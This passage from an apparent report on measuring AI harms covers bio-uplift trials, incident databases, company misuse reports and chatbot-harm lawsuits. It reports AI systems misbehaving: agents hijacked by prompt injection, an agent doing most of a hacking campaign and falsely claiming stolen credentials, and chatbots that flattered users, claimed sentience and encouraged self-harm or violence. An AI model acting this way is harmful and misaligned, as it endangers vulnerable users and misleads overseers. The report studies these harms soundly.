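The complaint about attackers' knowledge still holds. Contestants in the 2026 competition could read the agent's whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues say this is more permissive than typical real conditions, and they describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. The bound does not cover a patient criminal who adapts to the agent's replies within a conversation, which the contestants could not do.

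Gilmer's point about the stop sign also still holds. A criminal takes the easiest route, which may not involve defeating a well-defended model. Bengio and colleagues note that the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are modified open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. For those offenders, the refusals of a leading company's image generator are not much of an obstacle. How much a broken safeguard matters therefore depends partly on what the attacker would have done if it had held.

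### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of misuse, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. The paper is about open models, but the steps work for any model.

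1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what the attacker would do with the model.
2. Find out how large the risk already is, given search engines, textbooks and older software.
3. List the defences that already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes things worse, after allowing for steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to any added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

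Researchers found that much of the earlier work on misuse had skipped steps. A typical shortcut is to show that a model will explain something dangerous, but not whether the same information is available in a library.

A version of the argument is much older than language models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US cybersecurity agency's view that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get hold of such tools anyway. But attackers can much more plausibly obtain hacking software without help, since people copy and trade it, than years of laboratory experience.

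Results also depend on whether people working without the new model have only the internet or also every AI model already available. Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a company deciding about one release, since withholding the new model would not remove older open-weight models from people's computers. But repeating this comparison for each release can hide how much the total risk has grown. Suppose four releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the last. Each company could call its own contribution modest, even though the attacker's chance would have roughly doubled (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A comparison with the internet alone would show the full increase.

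### Trials of AI help for novices

Researchers have measured marginal risk most carefully in biology. They worry that a model could give an untrained person some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon, and they call any such gain in skill "uplift". They usually measure it with a controlled trial in which one group gets AI and the internet, the other gets only the internet, and both attempt the same tasks.

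Early trials found little evidence that AI makes misuse easier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two of them. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage. An exercise at the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. Two trials published in February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

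Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had scores on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a more skilled user could probably have got better results. The participants knew which group they were in, and a few found some of the questions online, but neither flaw seems likely to explain a fourfold difference.

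*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could do practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks representing the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with AI or with only the internet, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

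Four near-beginners in the trial completed the core steps with a chatbot's help, and five people in the control group completed them with search engines and videos. Without the control group, the chatbot result could have made an alarming headline.

Still, the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. With only nine successes, the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks, which they had not planned to do. This analysis suggests that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People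 with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish.

Forecasters had overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

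The results of the two trials probably differ partly because it is easier to hand over answering questions about biology to a machine than doing biology. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) weakened this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which used the transcripts to re-examine a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants with AI who reached this step as getting it right. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, so participants' lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the worst mistakes.

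The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about today's. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, points out that companies launched four new leading models during the trial. It proposes trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each release. The trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than a well-known set of biology test questions, and METR does not see money as the main obstacle to such trials.

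Both trials also studied novices. An experienced biologist is already much closer to being able to do harm and can spot a wrong answer, so a smaller amount of help might matter more. METR calls for trials with teams of experts but expects these trials to be much harder to run, partly because such teams are hard to recruit.

Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off, so their result applies to someone who has already got past the filters. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. If that is typical, the filters of mid-2025 would not have held back many novices. Harm would then have been limited mostly by how little the models' advice helped in the lab, and that limit weakens as the advice improves.

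### Misuse that companies have reported

Companies that run models on their own servers can search their customers' accounts for misuse, and some publish what they find. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. That November it described a campaign in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state attacked about 30 targets and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, though its output also included false reports of obtaining working login details.

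OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. It found that these networks mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods.

The extortion case involved only 17 organisations but did far more harm than the 62,000 successful attacks in the Gray Swan contest. It was also a different kind of misuse, because the criminal was Anthropic's customer and used the agent as a tool, whereas an indirect prompt injection hijacks someone else's agent. Dziemian and colleagues cite many demonstrations of such hijacking in live products, but security researchers carried out all of them.

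A broader survey, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, AI's largest role was in preparing attacks on a bigger scale, and AI systems were not yet carrying out whole attacks on their own. That last finding looks dated since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although those agents were taking part in a test and were not sent by criminals.

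Biological misuse has received the most careful trials, but these company reports from 2025 describe no biological attacks. That absence fits the finding that mid-2025 models gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. It can't establish that the danger was small, because very few people attempt a biological attack in any year, and a company would see their questions but not what they did afterwards.

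The companies are reporting on their own customers, and they choose which cases to publish. They have mixed incentives, because a dramatic case may show that a company is vigilant or that its product is powerful, but it may also embarrass the company. Outsiders can rarely check the accounts behind a case. Anthropic and OpenAI also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, so someone banned by either company can download one and carry on without appearing in the next report.

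## What do incident databases count, and what do they miss?

A company's misuse reports cover only its own customers. Researchers and policymakers who want a broader record of harm mostly use two public databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID), opened in 2020, relies on human editors, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, opened in 2023, relies on software that sorts the news every day. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both for harm to American workers. The OECD monitor returned 600 incidents from 19 months, while Ledford found 57 in the whole AIID. Ledford sorted the AIID's entries by hand and more strictly, but this can't fully explain the gap, because the AIID then held only 721 incidents on all subjects. The two databases also turn news into entries in very different ways.

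### How a news story becomes an entry

People send reports to the AIID, mostly news articles, and editors decide what each one documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five tests. The report must describe a specific event, and an AI system must have been involved. The harm must be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system. Somebody or something must have been harmed or nearly harmed. At least one source must support the essential facts.

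When an editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) finds a new event, they give it an incident ID. Later articles, lawsuits and official findings about that event go under the same ID. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the AIID lists one incident with two reports. Editors can make an exception for campaigns, for example by giving one ID to a series of fake election videos and another to a notable video in the series.

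The AI Incident Database (AIID) classes an event as near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage, such as a bank clerk stopping a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, so the AIID contains little evidence of how often such safeguards work. Demonstrations that never leave the laboratory don't count as incidents either. Editors can file them as "issues", a term for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Anthropic's blackmail study would be an issue at most. The break-in at Hugging Face also began as a test, but it should qualify as an incident because it harmed a real company.

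The OECD monitor uses language models to do the same work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to summarise the event and grade its severity.

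The software merges duplicates by finding the ten existing summaries most similar to each new one and using a model to check whether any describes the same event. But it collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. Lawsuits over a death often come months later, so one death can produce several entries.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three cases were left after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

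The monitor's total also includes hazards, such as Musk's warnings of extinction, so it is not a count of harms that have occurred. Ledford found in 2024 that 25% of the monitor's entries, and 35% of those that affected workers, were future threats.

### The totals so far

Both databases are growing. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises figures from Stanford's AI Index, lists 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. By early December 2026, the numbering on the AIID's *Large language model developers* page had reached at least 1783.

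Daniel Atherton, one of the guide's two authors, publishes a summary of new AIID entries every three months. Atherton counted 108 in the three months to January 2026, 109 in the next three, and 148 from May to July. The table uses the groups in Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and matches them with the slightly different groups Atherton used for the previous batch.

| Group | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 |
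|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence operations and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual imagery | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 9 | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
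| Policing and other public-sector decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Employment, pricing, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **109** | **148** |

The number of entries on political influence operations rose by more than half, from 16 to 25. Atherton warns against reading such changes as changes in how often incidents happen, because the groups partly reflect what the editors happened to research. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton went through local coverage and worked backwards in time. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 influence entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Without them, the group would have shrunk to 11 entries.

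### What else moves the numbers

News coverage has the largest influence on what incident databases count. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that journalists favour surprising or controversial cases, and that only a very small fraction of those cases reach the AIID. So when Rao and colleagues compare researchers' concerns with AIID cases, they are comparing them with an edited selection of the news.

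Driverless cars are a rare case in which the AIID can be checked against a fuller record, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month. The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.20.

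The comparison is a little unfair to the AIID, which includes some cases from outside California and whose sources have no reason to cover every minor collision. It included the events that mattered most for policy, such as the October 2023 crash that led the company Cruise to withdraw its cars. But a rise in AIID entries is almost no evidence that collisions have become more common.

News coverage also changes over time. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but each case becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, suggests that the second effect is much larger. If so, the databases increasingly undercount the most ordinary harms, such as deepfake scams against private individuals.

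Coverage also depends on language and country. In AIAAIC, another public collection, 46.9% of incidents come from the United States, 6.5% from the United Kingdom and 5.9% from China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). China, with over a billion people and a large AI industry, is unlikely to have only an eighth as much harm as the United States. Atherton and McGregor list press freedom and access to the courts among the factors that affect coverage. Searches of local media, like the one in Kosovo, improve coverage of neglected places but make quarterly counts harder to compare.

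Incidents can also enter the databases long after they happen. Abraham and colleagues put the average gap between event and report at 170 days for driverless cars, but the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. The May to July batch includes the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023. It leaves out several incidents with AI agents from late July, which the editors processed after the cut-off. The most recent months will therefore usually look quieter than they were.

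Finally, the entries are allegations. AIID titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly", and Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat a title as a finding of legal liability or technical cause. Entries generated by the OECD monitor's software can be worded less carefully. When the data company Icecat sued OpenAI in December 2026, alleging that it had copied a product database, the monitor listed the claim as an incident that had "directly led to claimed economic harm", though no court had yet ruled on it. Treating entries as allegations is fair to the accused companies, but it also means that the number of entries doesn't measure how often AI has been shown to cause harm.

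### When reports double and use triples

Even a complete and accurate list of harms can't show how often harm occurs without the number of uses or users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, which owns Google. OpenAI has one of the world's most popular AI products, so this ranking may reflect popularity as much as danger.

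Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both treat the number of reports as the result of three things:

reports = users × harms per user × share of harms that get reported

Suppose that reports of harm from a chatbot double in a year, from 100 to 200, while its users triple, from 10 million to 30 million. Reports per million users fall from 10 to about 6.7, or by a third. Whether the chatbot has become safer depends on the share of harms that get reported. If that share was 10% in the first year, there were 1,000 harms, or 100 per million users. The second year could then have gone in several ways:

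| Share of harms reported in year two | Harms in year two | Harms per million users | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as before | 2,000 | 67 | Down by a third |
| 5%, because journalists lose interest | 4,000 | 133 | Up by a third |
| 20%, because a lawsuit draws attention | 1,000 | 33 | Down by two thirds |

The same 200 reports are consistent with all three rows. In the first row, the chatbot is safer for each user, but twice as many people are harmed. A user choosing a chatbot would care most about the rate of harm, while a health service planning for patient numbers would care about the total.

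Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated how often chatbots mishandle conversations about suicide and self-harm with American users. They estimated that users had 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of failures rose by about two thirds.

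These figures are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots and users resemble those of OpenAI, which had published some relevant data, and they counted bad answers whether or not these led to injury. Allowing for the uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% chance that use had grown while the rate of failure had fallen. They could hardly have made an estimate without OpenAI's data.

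The OECD uses a different denominator, the number of AI-related events in the news. OECD researchers reported in January that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of these events (OECD, 2026). This measure corrects for the media's growing interest in AI, but not for growth in the use of AI. It would also fall if the news carried more stories about AI share prices, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

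### Attempts to repair the record

One fix is to grade incidents by severity. The AIID sets a low threshold for harm, and a simple count gives every entry the same weight. Its May to July batch includes both an automated system that reportedly skipped graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony and a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. The OECD's levels of incident, serious incident and disaster help separate such cases, and Perset and Aranda also distinguish serious hazards from ordinary ones.

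The severity levels are broad, however, so an incident with one death and an incident with twenty could both be classed as serious. The OECD monitor's software also assigns severity when it creates the entry, so the recorded severity may stay too low if a victim dies later.

Another approach is to count the people affected. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to do this for 12 AIID entries from 2025 that matched their question about self-harm. The total was between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of them came from two entries about general patterns, one of which concerned OpenAI's own statement about its users. Severity scores and victim counts are therefore no more reliable than the reports they are based on.

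Other researchers have borrowed methods from disease surveillance, where officials must also act on late and incomplete reports. Abraham and colleagues adjust incident counts for reporting delays, the amount of use and public attention. They then ask experts to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated".

For deepfakes, this method dated the main increase in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged. But nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated the availability of the tools from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Bookmarks are a better measure of programmers' interest than of criminals' activity, so the date is doubtful.

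Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Scams are the largest group in recent AIID batches, but we cannot tell from this evidence whether the risk per person targeted is rising or falling.

The most thorough fix would be mandatory reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists aviation, vehicle defects and vaccine reactions as areas that already have reporting systems. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Mandatory reports reduce the dependence on journalists, and regulators can demand usage figures at the same time. Aviation has good figures, and according to the AI Incident Database, its deaths per passenger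 mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

California's rules for driverless cars require companies to report miles driven as well as collisions. Abraham and colleagues used those figures to find that incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) had drifted down per million miles while the raw number stayed flat, though the decline could have been due to chance. Most AI products have no equivalent rule, and the few existing legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow.

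### Harms that leave no entry

Even with better reporting, incident databases can't record events that haven't happened. A count of hazards mostly shows how often people warn about something, and a record without a catastrophe is only weak evidence of safety. A disaster with a 2% chance each year would be absent from a six-year record about 89% of the time (0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89).

Slow harms are also hard to record because they have no single event to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of artists whose work gradually loses value. A database can record a copyright violation but probably won't record the loss of commissions over ten years. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. Every case in that study came through a journalist,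 a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none included a child's own account. A child who has slowly withdrawn from friends in favour of a chatbot may not think of it as harm or have anyone to report it to.

In other cases, the victims can't tell that they have been harmed. If a hiring system scores older applicants slightly lower, some of them will lose jobs they would otherwise have got, but no individual can know whether they are one of them. A statistical study could reveal the pattern, but under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a disparity without identifiable events is an issue, not an incident.

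Some harms are too common to list one at a time. TIME cited an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. At that rate, it would produce more images in 20 minutes than the AIID has entries. For harms this common, and for those too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

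## How strong is the evidence that AI systems have harmed their users?

There is good evidence that chatbots have given dangerous replies to people in crisis, because records of the conversations often survive. The evidence that those replies caused deaths or mental illness is weaker, and it can't yet show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. AI's role in causing harm is clearer in fraud and sexual deepfakes, but the victims often never used the system.

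### The lawsuits so far

Character.AI lets people chat with invented or real-life characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sewell had sexualised conversations with a Game of Thrones chatbot before he died. In another case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering the teenager's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

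No court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In May 2025 the judge let Garcia's claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that this left open whether a chatbot is legally a "product". Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court filings contain no admission of liability. A settlement is poor evidence either way, since a company may pay because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid a trial.

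Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought twelve of them together in February under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The judge left out a thirteenth for now because the court had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. OpenAI supported coordination, and Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order concerns how the courts will manage the cases and contains no finding about what ChatGPT did.

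In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, the plaintiffs' lawyers blamed particular design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, round-the-clock availability, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests). They also stated as fact that chatbots like ChatGPT can cause psychosis, a claim the medical evidence does not yet support.

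OpenAI's defence in the Raine case depends on whether ChatGPT caused the harm. According to Bloomberg Law, the company told the court that Adam Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used ChatGPT. If that is right, ChatGPT can't have started those thoughts, but it could still have made them worse. A bad reply is also most likely to harm people who are already at risk.

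The October 2026 filings include a case without that history, according to the family. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib was a healthy 15-year-old with no mental health problems, and that over three months ChatGPT led him to believe that life was suffering and death was freedom. It adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If this is right, it removes one rival explanation, though teenagers with no known history sometimes die by suicide without having used a chatbot. The other two plaintiffs it announced that week, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation gave them psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

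Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. State attorneys general brought eight of them. Habib's family, Hill, Works and another individual brought one each, and the remaining complaint is a proposed class action over children's data.

The suits now cover a wide range of alleged harms. In June a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). In another case, the plaintiff says the chatbot drove a mentally ill man to violence (*OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Courthouse News). A federal judge let that case continue, but only because a similar case in a state court might not resolve it.

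Cause may be easier to establish in a suit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If the schedule is in the chat log, doctors can judge whether it was dangerous, and her medical records may show whether she followed it. A court has no such definite evidence to check when it must decide how months of philosophical conversation affected a teenager.

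None of these cases has yet led to a finding that a chatbot caused a death. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that there were about two dozen suits and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was still approving the lawyers' leadership team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The number of suits is growing partly because lawyers are finding clients, so the growth doesn't show whether harm is becoming more common. The suits may matter more as a source of documents, because the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of data from OpenAI. The Character.AI cases settled before any court had weighed such evidence.

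### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so readers can convert OpenAI's shares into numbers of people.

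| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once. Multiplying a row by 52 would not give a correct yearly figure either, since many of the same people probably appear week after week.

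To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of distress, asked outside clinicians to review them, and searched real conversations for matches. It warned that the numbers might change substantially as its methods improved. The main difficulty is that these conversations are so rare that most of the ones a detector flags could be false alarms. If 700 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem but did not publish its detector's error rates.

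Even perfect figures of this kind would measure distress, not harm caused by the product, because someone may open ChatGPT when they are already suicidal. But with this many users in distress, even a low rate of bad replies would affect many people. If 1.2 million people a week discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT and it gives 1% of them a bad answer, that is 12,000 people a week.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80% in actual use, but it didn't give the original rate, so we can't tell how many remain. On a test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated model met the company's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released that August. OpenAI had picked those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the 27% doesn't measure performance in ordinary use. Clinicians found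 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The later estimate by Mengesha and colleagues for American users draws partly on OpenAI's data, so it does not confirm these figures independently.

### Patient records and chat logs

Psychiatrists in Denmark started with people who were already ill, searching the health records of nearly 54,000 patients for notes that mentioned chatbots. The search found 181 notes, according to Futurism. Aarhus University's *New research* reports several cases in which chatbot use appeared to have done harm, mostly by worsening delusions but possibly also mania, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot may have contributed to harm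 in 38 patients.

That is about 7 in every 10,000 patients, but it is not a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot. The count is probably too low, since the researchers could find a case only if a member of staff had asked about chatbot use and written it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, said in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that the cases were "the tip of the iceberg". He also thought that part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of the technology, so the problem has probably grown more slowly than the recorded cases have.

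The records also can't show whether the heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and spend all night with a chatbot, in which case the heavy use is a symptom. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, the doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the psychosis, but they thought it was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review, concludes that the evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. It adds that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis.

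Chat logs give a much closer view. Moore and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had been psychologically harmed. The logs contained 391,562 messages. The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as "the user shows delusional thinking", and had a language model apply them to every message. To check the model, they labelled 560 messages by hand. They agreed only moderately with one another, and the model agreed with them slightly less.

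Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their own messages and showed some sign of sycophancy in more than 80%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, it usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging.

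This is the best evidence that the conversations described in the lawsuits do take place. It is weak evidence of how common they are, since many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study also has no comparison group. A chatbot that flatters deluded users in 80% of its messages may flatter everybody else just as often, in which case flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to run much longer after one side had expressed romantic interest or affection, but they note that such talk could either cause the heavy use or result from it.

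### Why individual deaths can't reveal a small effect

Suicide is common enough that many users of any very popular product will die by it, whether or not the product has any effect. Suppose that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users have a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average:

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year

Many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died, some of them about dying. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths. These would look just like the other 72,000, so no family could know whether their relative's death was one of the 720.

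Counting all the deaths would not settle the matter either, because nobody knows exactly how many to expect. The users are not a cross-section of the world, so their true rate could easily be 8 or 10 instead of 9. That would change the expected total by 8,000 deaths, eleven times the 720 extra deaths we are looking for. If the expected number were known exactly, an extra 720 might stand out, since chance alone would typically move the total by about 270 in a year (the square root of 72,000).

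The usual remedy is a comparison between people who use the product and similar people who don't, ideally assigned at random. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the conventional 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups. Detecting a doubling of the rate, from 9 to 18 per 100,000, would take about 260,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 1% rise would take about 1.75 billion in each. Even a trial that split all of ChatGPT's users in half could reliably detect only effects of about 2% or more.

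Unless chatbots have a large effect on deaths, researchers could learn more by studying outcomes that happen more often, such as suicidal thoughts, hospital admissions or relapses, and groups at much higher risk than the average user. One such group is the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week. OpenAI could release a change in the model's behaviour to a randomly chosen half of users first, and compare signs of distress in the two halves over the following weeks. No outsider can do this, because only the company knows which version each person had. Chat logs would also show the order of events, including whether a delusion first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's. Linking consenting patients' logs to their medical records would help to show whether bad replies came before a relapse.

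A court can reasonably find for one family even if chatbots' average effect on users' risk of death is small or unknown, because the effect is unlikely to be spread evenly. Most people may be unaffected while a few are affected badly, and a log in which a chatbot helps someone plan their death is good evidence that this person was one of the few. If chatbots instead raised everybody's risk by 1%, the chance that the chatbot was responsible for any given user's death would be about 1% (0.01/1.01), far short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply.

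### The people whom chatbots help

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT lowered the suicide rate by 1%, it would prevent 720 suicides a year, and nobody could identify the people it saved. Someone whom a chatbot persuades to ring a friend has no reason to sue, and doctors have little reason to record it. Lawsuits, incident databases and the Danish search for harm are therefore all far more likely to pick up the people whom chatbots hurt than the people they help.

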